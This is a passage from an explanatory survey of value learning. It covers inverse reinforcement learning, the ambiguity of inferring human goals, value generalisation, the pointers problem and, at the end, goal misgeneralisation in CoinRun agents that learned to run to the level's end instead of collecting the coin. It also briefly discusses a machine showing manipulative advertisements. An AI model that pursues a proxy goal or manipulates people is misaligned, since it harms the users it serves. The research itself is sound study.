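A program can learn more of a person's ranking if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the commuter always took the train, the program would know that the train was best, but not whether the bus was nearly as good or much worse. Twelve bus rides in a hundred suggest a modest difference, and one in a thousand suggests a large one. With unlimited data and a correct model, the program could therefore learn a Boltzmann-rational person's whole ranking of policies, but not a perfectly rational person's. Watching the perfectly rational person in other environments, such as during a rail strike, would reveal some of the rest.

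Both methods depend on knowing how the person turns rewards into actions, which is a bigger problem.

### Three readings of one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To make inference as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment.

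Suppose somebody always takes the stairs instead of the lift. At least three pairs fit:

| Reading | Reward for stairs | Reward for lift | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs whatever the rewards are |

All three readings predict that the person will take the stairs every time. A helpful machine would hold open the door to the stairs under the first, call the lift under the second, and do nothing under the third.

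Every explanation of behaviour has an anti-rational counterpart that makes the same predictions, however absurd it looks. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (−p, −R) and (p, R) predict exactly the same behaviour. More generally, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

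Acting cautiously doesn't guarantee a machine low regret either. Its regret is the return it loses by not acting optimally for the person's true reward function. Whatever the machine does, some reward function fits everything it has seen and gives it a regret of at least half the largest possible.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

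1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and this takes only a short instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each reading in the table takes only a few instructions to construct from the policy. The rational reading, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does.
3. All three readings are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits can be.
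4. Turning a sensible pair into its negative adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

If the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long, each of the three readings might take a few hundred bits more to describe, and no pair could take much less than a million.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complicated than these three, because it contains information that the policy doesn't, including which choices were mistakes. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things. A true account of a buyer would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias, and why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, we still can't use simplicity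 to distinguish what somebody wants from its opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The no-goal reading is still among the simplest if the measure also counts computing time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three readings, but a combination of them could still meet that requirement. For example, it could treat the person as having no goal in some situations and as being rewarded for whatever they do in the others.

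Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness rules out the goal "do whatever this person does" for the same reason that it rules out the wind-up toy's utility function. It also allows only goals that the person is good at achieving, which excludes the possibility that they reliably get the opposite of what they want. This assumption about the planner is sensible, but nobody could have learned it from the policy.

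### Assumptions about how people plan

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this one normative, and recommend looking for a small set of them. They are hopeful because people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Since people face the same ambiguity as machines, they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

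Looking inside the planner might provide some of the information that behaviour can't. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has a better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they already knew which part of it represented the cards.

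The choice of planner also affects what a machine may do to people. Suppose it shows someone a manipulative advertisement and the person buys the product. If the machine assumes that the person chose rationally, it will conclude that they wanted the product and that the advertisement helped. If it assumes that advertisements can override people's judgement, it will treat the purchase as evidence of harm.

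Researchers often start from Boltzmann rationality and add specific biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows why this is worthwhile. In one example, a person in a grid can see only a few steps ahead, so they head for a reward at the bottom because a larger one at the top is out of sight. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the bottom reward is almost as good as the top one. Across random environments and a driving simulation, using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality even made the rewards easier to infer.

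### Small errors in the human model

No model of people will ever be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate work out which errors each standard model can tolerate. An error in β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. If the program assumes β = 2 for the commuter, it infers a difference of 1 between train and bus instead of 2, but it still ranks the train above the bus.

The Boltzmann model also gives the right optimal policy for anyone who sometimes takes each action but takes the best ones most often, even if their mistakes follow a different pattern. It ranks all the other policies correctly only if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some β. The model of perfect rationality is not robust to any errors. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong description of what actions do.

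Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that assuming a slightly wrong discount rate can lead to an inferred reward that is far from the true one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5.

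Shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose a program assumes a discount rate of 0.90 and finds a reward function that explains somebody's walk home. It can add the shaping reward

0.90 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the result will explain the walk just as well, however large the potentials are. But if the person's real rate is 0.89, and a machine plans for them at that rate, the potentials no longer cancel. Each visit to a place now earns an extra 0.01 × Φ. If the program happened to give a park bench a potential of 1,000, each visit to the bench earns an extra 10, before discounting, and the machine may send the walker there again and again.

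A similar problem arises when the program is slightly wrong about what actions do. If it models a coin as fair, it can't distinguish a reward of 0 for every toss from a reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails. If the coin actually lands heads 51% of the time, the second reward averages 20 per toss.

These are worst cases. A program that favors small rewards would be unlikely to assign a bench a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions could help, but the restricted set has to include the true reward function.

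They also prove that tiny changes in the observed policy can produce a reward function with almost the opposite ranking. In the simplest case, somebody picks one brand of tea 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%. A slight disturbance reverses the percentages, and the inferred ranking reverses with them. This reversal matters little, because somebody so close to indifferent would hardly mind getting the wrong tea. The distance measure doesn't account for this, since it compares rankings and not how much is at stake.

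Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a case in which a small error in the model leads to a large error in the reward, but they do it by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. For better-behaved models they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

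The error in the human model is how far the assumed action probabilities diverge, on average, from the person's real ones. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it doesn't become more attractive again when the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in grids and a lunar landing game, including a test with data from real people, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

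Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor measure, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite ways. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Both sets of results can hold. The optimistic bound suggests that better models of people will usually lead to better rewards, but the worst-case theorems show that a designer can't rely on this without also restricting the rewards.

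### Inverse planning

One way to restrict the goals a program considers is to give it a short list. The program then works backwards from actions to goals, as in the model of compositional desires by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues. Psychologists call this inverse planning.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home and starts walking east, heading for either a grocery shop to the northeast or their workplace to the southeast. Both places remain equally far away, so a program that assumes people take the shortest route cannot infer which one the person is going to. But this person likes to walk to the shop through a park to the north, so they rarely start east when they want groceries.

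Suppose each step east has a probability of 80% if the person is going to work and 20% if they are going to the shop. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds of work = old odds × (0.8 / 0.2)

If the two destinations are equally likely at the start, the odds of work are 4 to 1 after one step and 16 to 1 after two. The probability of work therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.94. A third step raises it above 0.98.

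This calculation treats each step as a separate piece of evidence. If roadworks have closed the path to the north, the closure explains every step east. The steps then provide no evidence about the destination, but the program's confidence still increases with each one.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested in 2009 whether people reason like this. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, participants watched an animated figure move through simple mazes with three marked places and rated how likely each was to be its goal. The best model's predictions correlated with these ratings at more than 0.9, and in most of the experiments the best model allowed the figure's goal to change along the way. The experiments can't show how often the models or the participants were right, because the figure had no goal of its own.

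People also make plans that fail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) accounts for this by assuming that people plan only a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Suppose somebody in a puzzle uses their only key on the wrong door and can no longer reach a gem. A program that assumes perfect planning will infer that they never wanted the gem, while one that allows for limited planning can infer that they wanted it and made a mistake. In simulated puzzles, this approach identified goals more accurately than a standard form of Bayesian IRL, even when the agent had failed or turned back.

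GRAIL learns a separate policy for each goal from examples of how people pursue it, including their detours and bad habits. It uses no theory of planning. Given new behaviour, it picks the goal whose policy best matches the observed actions. Elhadad and colleagues tested it on a small grid and a simulated robot arm using the F₁ score, which penalizes missed goals and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When agents on the grid had a consistent bias, GRAIL scored close to 1, while a method that had learned optimal behaviour for each goal scored between 0.3 and 0.5. When the robot arm behaved optimally, GRAIL did about as well as the other method or slightly worse.

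An assistant should also recognise a goal before the person has reached it. In one set of tests with six possible goals, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.42 after seeing the first 10% of a journey and 0.84 after 30%, while the rival method scored 0.31 and 0.57.

The biases in these tests were simpler than most human biases. Some agents on the grid, for example, turned around and back again before each move. GRAIL also needs someone to label each example with what the agent was trying to achieve. These labels supply the information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing from behaviour.

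### When the true goal is missing

Choosing from a list of structured goals takes much less evidence than estimating an unrestricted reward function. After two steps, the program was 94% confident that the person's goal was the workplace, whereas a reward function over 25 squares has 25 numbers to estimate, most of them for squares the person never visited. The program can also use a goal like "get to work" to predict what the person will do when a street closes, while a reward function might have attached the reward to the street. Finally, the list leaves out explanations in which the person hates their workplace but is bad at avoiding it.

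But the program has to choose from the list even when the person's true goal isn't on it. If the person is walking east to a post office, after two steps the program will still assign a 94% probability to the goal of going to work. The probabilities only compare the listed goals with each other, so they don't show whether any of them is right.

Adding "something else" to the list helps in some cases. Suppose this option gives each step a 50% chance of going east and 50% of going north, and starts out as likely as each of the other two. If the person takes five steps east and five north, "work" and "shop" each give the sequence a probability of 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, while "something else" gives it 0.5¹⁰, about nine times as much. The program would then be 82% confident that neither destination was the goal. But the extra option doesn't help when somebody walks steadily east to the post office, because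 they look exactly like somebody going to work.

An unrestricted reward function could represent the post office or a taste for parks that nobody had thought to list, but it brings back the ambiguity that the list removed. Grammars and programs for goals offer a compromise, because they can describe far more goals than a designer could list while still favouring short ones. They can still miss the right goal, which may be too long to find or may use a concept that the language lacks.

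### What a measure of goal-directedness adds

IRL always infers a goal, even when no goal explains the behaviour well, and MEG can detect these cases. Suppose a bread stall is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a square, and somebody who turns at random happens to find it on 52 mornings out of 100. IRL will infer a slight preference for bread. The MEG score is only about 0.0008 out of a possible 0.69, so a value learner should ignore the result.

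MEG can also detect some habits. Someone who always turns left out of habit will find the moving stall half the time, so their score for bread is zero. But if the stall is always on the left, the same habit gets the maximum score of 0.69, as if the person badly wanted bread. To recognise the habit, the researcher needs situations where the habit and the goal lead to different actions, as in the devaluation test.

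However, we can't use MEG to choose between the three readings of the person on the stairs. It gives R and −R the same score, just as it gives the same score to a mouse that runs towards the cheese and one that runs away. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of negative scores, which would separate R from −R, but only by assuming that people usually succeed at what they are trying to do.

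MEG doesn't rule out the no-goal reading either, because it compares a goal with random behaviour, not with a fixed list of reactions. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices comes closer, since a device can have such a list. A high MEG score therefore doesn't show that the reward function IRL found is the right one, though a low score is a good reason to distrust it.

### Learning from people who fall short

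Two papers from May 2026 drop the assumption that people already act well. The first, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The program has data on what the user watches but not on how much they enjoy it.

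They first assume only that the user is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. The program can then simply predict, at each step, that the user's favourite is whatever the user chose last time. When there is only one situation to learn about, the program's total loss from following these predictions is at most the user's own total loss plus 1. But no method can guarantee learning the rest of the reward function, such as whether comedies are a close second, so if the service ran out of thrillers, the program would have no basis for choosing what to offer.

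The program can learn more if the user settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour, because the occasional comedy then carries information. If β is 1 and the user ends up choosing thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, the reward for thrillers is higher than for comedies by log 3.5, or about 1.25, and the reward for comedies is higher than for westerns by log 2, or about 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a method based on such frequencies recovers the rewards, apart from a constant that the program has to know in advance. The proof doesn't address whether the user chooses comedies and westerns by mistake or out of a taste for variety.

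Kim and colleagues consider several people, none of whom acts optimally. Someone specifies the most that each person could fall short of the best possible return, and the program keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. The method doesn't assume any particular pattern of mistakes.

Suppose there are three routes across a city, A, B and C, with rewards that add up to 1. One driver splits their trips equally between A and B, and another between A and C. Each driver falls short by at most 0.5.

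- If the whole reward is for A, both drivers fall short by 0.5, so this reward function is allowed.
- If the whole reward is for B, the first driver falls short by 0.5 but the second falls short by 1, so the program rejects it.
- If the whole reward is for C, the first driver falls short by 1, so the program rejects it too.

Neither driver is good, but they make different mistakes, and their combined behaviour favours the route they share. Two drivers still aren't enough to rule out a reward of ⅔ for B and ⅓ for C. Adding more people can only shrink the set of allowed rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough variety in the data and tight enough limits, the program can recover rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal, even if nobody comes close to following it. They also construct cases in which two standard methods keep making a large error while theirs succeeds.

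The guarantee depends on the stated limits being correct. If the second driver falls short by 0.7 and the stated limit is 0.5, the program may throw out the true reward function. It is also hard to know how far a person falls short without already knowing what they want. A driving instructor might be able to judge this for a pupil, because instructors and pupils mostly agree on what good driving is, but it's less clear who could judge it for somebody's choice of career.

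Even a correctly inferred goal may not predict what somebody will do in a new situation, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on how it could behave in an environment where nobody has observed it. An observer with only behavioural data can't make tighter predictions than these bounds allow, because different internal models can produce the same behaviour in familiar surroundings. For example, somebody who leaves home early whenever it snows may believe that snow slows the traffic or that it fills the buses. Either belief, combined with the goal of getting to work on time, explains their behaviour so far. But if they buy a car, they will keep leaving early on snowy days only if they believe that snow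 slows the traffic.

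## From goals people show to values they do not

Even a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would miss values that never affect what people do, like de Font-Reaulx's wish for a bedroom free of scorpions. It would also miss values about technologies that don't exist yet or disasters that have never happened, because nobody has had a chance to react to them. Predicting these values from the few that people reveal is what de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. A machine can agree with a person about every value they communicate and still be wrong about the rest.

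Statistics are enough to predict some values. Spotify, for example, uses what similar listeners enjoy to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works in general, because many situations are too personal for other people's choices to be a good guide, and there is no data on outcomes that have never occurred. The problem also grows as machines become more powerful. A program that picks the next song only has to predict musical taste, but a machine that could cause a new kind of catastrophe has to predict what people would think of it.

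### Inferring values from other values

People seem to solve this problem all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. The explanation de Font-Reaulx gives for this confidence has four steps:

1. People act to get what they want, given what they believe, as inverse planning assumes.
2. The same relation holds between values, as with Miriam's vaccination and her wish to avoid flu.
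3. A person's more basic values and beliefs therefore determine how much they value many other outcomes, including ones they have never thought about.
4. A program that models somebody's beliefs and values can use the same reasoning to infer new values from known ones, as well as from actions.

De Font-Reaulx turns this into a formula for how much a person values an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

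Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each x is another outcome that o affects. Impact is how much o changes the expected value of each x, according to the person's beliefs.

Suppose a machine knows that a mother of two cares about her children's health, but has never seen her do anything about air pollution. Let a child's developing asthma have a value of −100 and not developing it a value of 0. She believes that a child's risk is 8% in polluted air and 5% in clean air. For each child, the impact of clean air is

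(−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.08) = 3

With two children, she values clean air at 6, even if she doesn't care about it for its own sake. If she thought pollution was harmless, she would value clean air at 0.

The machine may be uncertain about what she believes. If it assigns a 70% probability to the first belief and 30% to the belief that pollution is harmless, its estimate is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Suppose she then buys an air purifier. If 40% of parents who worry about pollution buy one and only 5% of other parents do, the probability that she worries rises to about 95%, and the estimate rises to 5.7. The machine can then predict that she would prefer a school away from the main road, even though she has never had to choose a school.

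The formula must be corrected before it can handle longer chains of reasoning. Suppose the council plans to close a road, which would raise the chance of clean air from 20% to 70%. Clean air has a value of 6, so closing the road should be worth half of that, or 3. But the formula gives polluted air a value of −6, which makes the difference between clean and polluted air 12 and the value of closing the road 6. Setting the value of polluted air to zero fixes this case. De Font-Reaulx presents the formula as a simplified proposal and doesn't test it in an experiment.

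### Values that do not follow from others

The chain of reasons has to end somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that a man may exercise for his health and want health because sickness is painful, but can't give a further reason for hating pain. The r terms in the formula represent these ultimate ends, and the formula doesn't predict them. For example, knowing that the mother cares about her children doesn't help us work out whether she cares about the survival of tigers in a forest she will never visit.

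How much this matters depends on how many ultimate ends people have and how widely they share them. The scorpion is an easy case because almost everyone wants to avoid being stung. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain calculates expected values, but that doesn't show that people have only a few ultimate ends. Reasoning up the chain is also less certain than reasoning down it. The mother might have bought the purifier for her own hay fever, in which case she may not mind which school her children attend.

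Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, measured how well some of a person's values predict others. They used answers from about 93,000 people to the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion, trust and politics. For each of 800 people, a language model read up to 200 of their answers and then guessed the answers to 39 other questions. These are the results for a version of the test that groups similar answers together:

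| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| A small model (Llama-3.1-8B) trained on other people's answers | 73.6% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

Knowing 200 of somebody's answers helped GPT-4o, but not enough to beat guessing the most common answer. Both models are old, so the results are poor evidence of what current models can do. The last row is more informative because it doesn't depend on a language model's abilities. Finding similar people worked better than GPT-4o's attempt to reason about the individual, which is the opposite of what de Font-Reaulx's argument would suggest.

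Statistical prediction has an advantage on this survey, however, because thousands of other people had answered every question in it. No such data would exist for a new kind of catastrophe. The results also varied by subject. With the 200 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values rose from 37% to 73%, while its accuracy on economic values stayed at 58%. The gain on religious values may be because a person's religious views follow from a few central beliefs, or only because the survey asks several similar questions about religion.

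### Mistaken beliefs and reflection

The formula uses the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they believe it has little effect on their health, but leaves open whether a machine should help them smoke. A machine that had learned only a utility function would represent that this person likes smoking, while one that had also learned the reason could detect that the value depends on a mistaken belief and tell the smoker about the risks before deciding what to do.

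Reflection can also change which values are basic. *Value systematization* describes how people reinterpret some of their values as means to others. One psychological theory lists five foundations of morality, but many Westerners have come to prioritize preventing harm and treat the other four as means to that end. They are much less likely than other people to condemn an act that breaks a taboo but harms nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented. A child's desire to win games may likewise grow into a desire for large-scale achievements.

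A learner that inferred a person's values before such a change would make wrong predictions afterwards. If it had learned only which values the person held, and not how they revise them, it also couldn't determine whether they would welcome the change.

### What a person's concepts refer to

In the example of the mother, we assumed that the machine knows what she means by clean air. She may judge it by haze and smell, while the machine has separate measurements of ozone, soot and a dozen gases. It needs to know which combinations count as "clean", and it can't rely only on her judgement, because she wants the air to be clean, not just to seem clean.

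In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are things people infer rather than observe directly, such as trees or other people's happiness. These variables belong to a person's own model of the world, and a machine with a different model may have nothing that matches them. Wentworth calls the difficulty of finding a match the pointers problem.

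Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. Most people won't notice it in the pictures, so they will rank that world as highly as one without it. If a picture does show mass graves, perhaps from a news report, they will rank that world low. The system may conclude that people mainly want to keep genocides out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't predict the results of all those actions.

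If the system plans with the person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong. But if it plans with its own, better model, that model may not include the things the person values.

### Translating between models

One line of answer is to translate. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has a utility function defined on an old model of the world and then adopts a new one. It proposes a function φ that turns each state of the new model into states of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state by translating it and applying the old utility function:

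new utility = U(φ(new state))

The best φ makes the two models' predictions agree most closely. To check a candidate φ, the agent translates a situation into the old model, predicts what an action will do there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. In the clean air example, φ might translate a reading of high ozone and no smoke into a 70% chance of "polluted" and a 30% chance of "clean". If clean air is worth 6 and polluted air 0, this reading is worth 1.8.

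Some concepts translate better than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything the two observations have in common, so that once its value is known, one observation provides no further information about the other. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if she could also work hers out from either observation alone:

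Alice's variable = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature is an example. If two separate samples come from a gas at a uniform temperature, either one is enough to work out that temperature, which accounts for everything the samples have in common.

To prove this, first suppose Alice can work out her variable from either observation alone. Her variable is then part of what the observations have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine hers. Conversely, suppose the guarantee holds. Bob is free to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each of them.

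The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because exact cases are rare. But many variables that people care about don't meet its condition even roughly. For example, people can't tell from either of two photographs whether a smiling stranger is really happy, so the theorem guarantees nothing about happiness based on those photographs, though other observations might work better. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, at least about the observations used, and it shows only that a translation exists, not how a machine could find it.

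### Trusting a better model

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) doubts that translation is the right aim. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other, rather than a single hidden condition. Suppose people could only think of depression as one thing, while an AI system understood all the connections between the problems but had no concept of depression. If no good translation existed, the system shouldn't simply use the least bad one. It also shouldn't aim to convince people that their depression is gone.

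Demski suggests judging the system from the person's point of view. A person may come to believe that the system's estimates of how depressed somebody is are more accurate than their own, just as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. The system would then pursue people's values using models that people believe track what they care about. Its estimates have to match the truth rather than people's own estimates, because otherwise it could succeed by fooling them. This approach does not require a perfect translation, but it depends on people judging well which systems to trust.

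Concepts that refer to nothing are harder still. Demski describes a society in which people say that honesty and caring for family are important because they make their ancestors' ghosts happy. If these people learned that ghosts don't exist, they might keep these values, give up everything they had justified by ghosts, or keep only what they would have valued without the ghosts.

Under De Font-Reaulx's formula, if honesty is valuable only for its effect on ghosts, it has no value when there are no ghosts. That answer is definite but perhaps wrong, because most people would probably remain attached to honesty. This suggests that the reasons people give for a value aren't always what sustains it. Demski thinks people in this position would need help working out how to change their values, and wouldn't want a machine to treat their first reaction as final.

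### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, splits the problem of learning values into two parts. The first is each value's grounding, or what it means in a particular setting, which they assume everyone shares. The second is each person's value system, or how much weight that person gives to each value.

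In their example, a driver chooses between two routes and cares about efficiency and sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver prefers the motorway, even though the city route is more efficient and the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The preference depends on the size of the differences between the routes' scores as well as their direction. If the motorway's efficiency score were −2.3 instead of −2.1, the driver would prefer the city route.

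The program first learns what each value means from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number for *how much* better one sequence is than the other on that value. A neural network uses these comparisons to learn a reward function for each value. The program then watches an individual and uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to find the weights on these values that best explain their behaviour. Because the weights apply to any option the program can score, it can predict choices the person has never faced.

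Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in two environments. In the first, firefighters weighed good professional practice against saving as many lives as possible, whatever the danger to themselves. The program recovered each firefighter's weights to within about 0.002, and more than 99% of the time it correctly predicted which of two action sequences the firefighter would prefer.

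The second environment was a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, where drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned to choose the same routes as each driver, apart from ties, but its estimates of their weights were sometimes wrong. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, which gave some weight to sustainability even though the driver was indifferent to it.

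The program made this mistake because faster roads also tended to use less fuel, so several sets of weights explained the same routes. The error did little harm in this environment, where 95% of the program's predictions about pairs of routes were still right. But if the driver bought a car that used less energy at low speeds, the program might choose slower roads to save energy, which this driver doesn't care about. Copying somebody's behaviour perfectly is therefore not enough to predict their choices once two values stop favouring the same options.

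The tests were also easier than real life because the program had direct access to the simulated people's policies, instead of having to estimate them from a limited number of examples. The method needs a list of the relevant values in advance and assumes that people agree on what each one means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always agree. To some people, for instance, fairness means a balance of give and take, and to others it means sharing work equally.

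### Whether the structure has to come first

Researchers disagree about how much they need to know about the structure of values before they build a system to learn them. Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed don't define values. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) objects to separating the problem of how to align a machine from the problem of which values to align it with. If knowing more about values could make alignment easier, it is worth finding out what they are and how the brain produces them.

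Some alignment researchers go further and argue that understanding the structure of human goals may be necessary. Without it, they say, nobody could define an aligned machine precisely or check whether a machine had found the right structure by itself. One proposal is to look past people's preferences to the process in the brain that produces their decisions.

Their critics reply that "human values" is a vague idea, so its structure is as hard to write down as its content. They would rather design a learning process that people have good reason to trust. They also point out that friends usually want good things for each other without having a theory of each other's values. Defenders of the first view answer that a friend's misunderstandings do limited damage because a friend has limited power. Demski suggests reducing the knowledge needed at the start by giving a machine the goal of cooperating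 with people. That goal could be much simpler to describe than everything people value, though somebody still has to specify what the machine should learn from.

The critics are probably right that a full theory of values isn't necessary. Jiang and colleagues didn't give their small model an account of how values fit together, yet training it on other people's answers raised its accuracy from 54% to 74%. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner still needs some assumptions about how people turn values into actions.

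Specifying too much also has a drawback. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe drivers who normally put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. Their program can't represent this pattern because it gives each driver a single set of weights, though the researchers hope to add context-dependent weights. A large neural network could probably learn the pattern without help, but its designers would find it much harder to tell what it had learned.

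## Checking which goal a trained system has learned

A system trained to maximise a good reward function, whether written by hand or learned from people, may still learn to pursue something else. Training adjusts the system until it scores well in the situations it meets, and several goals may lead to equally high scores there. This problem is separate from errors in the stated objective, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both.

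### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

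Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines this formally using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. Under this definition, a system has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new situation and a goal still explains its behaviour better than a list of reactions does.

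The score alone can overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline that ignored the coin got it 55.5% of the time, because the coin was often on the way.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward was correct in every training maze, but training didn't determine whether the colour or the shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity in IRL, except that here the trained system has learned one of several goals, and the designer has to find out which.

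A trained system may not have learned a single goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated the value of each situation. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value reaching the wall.

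### Making rare situations count

More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

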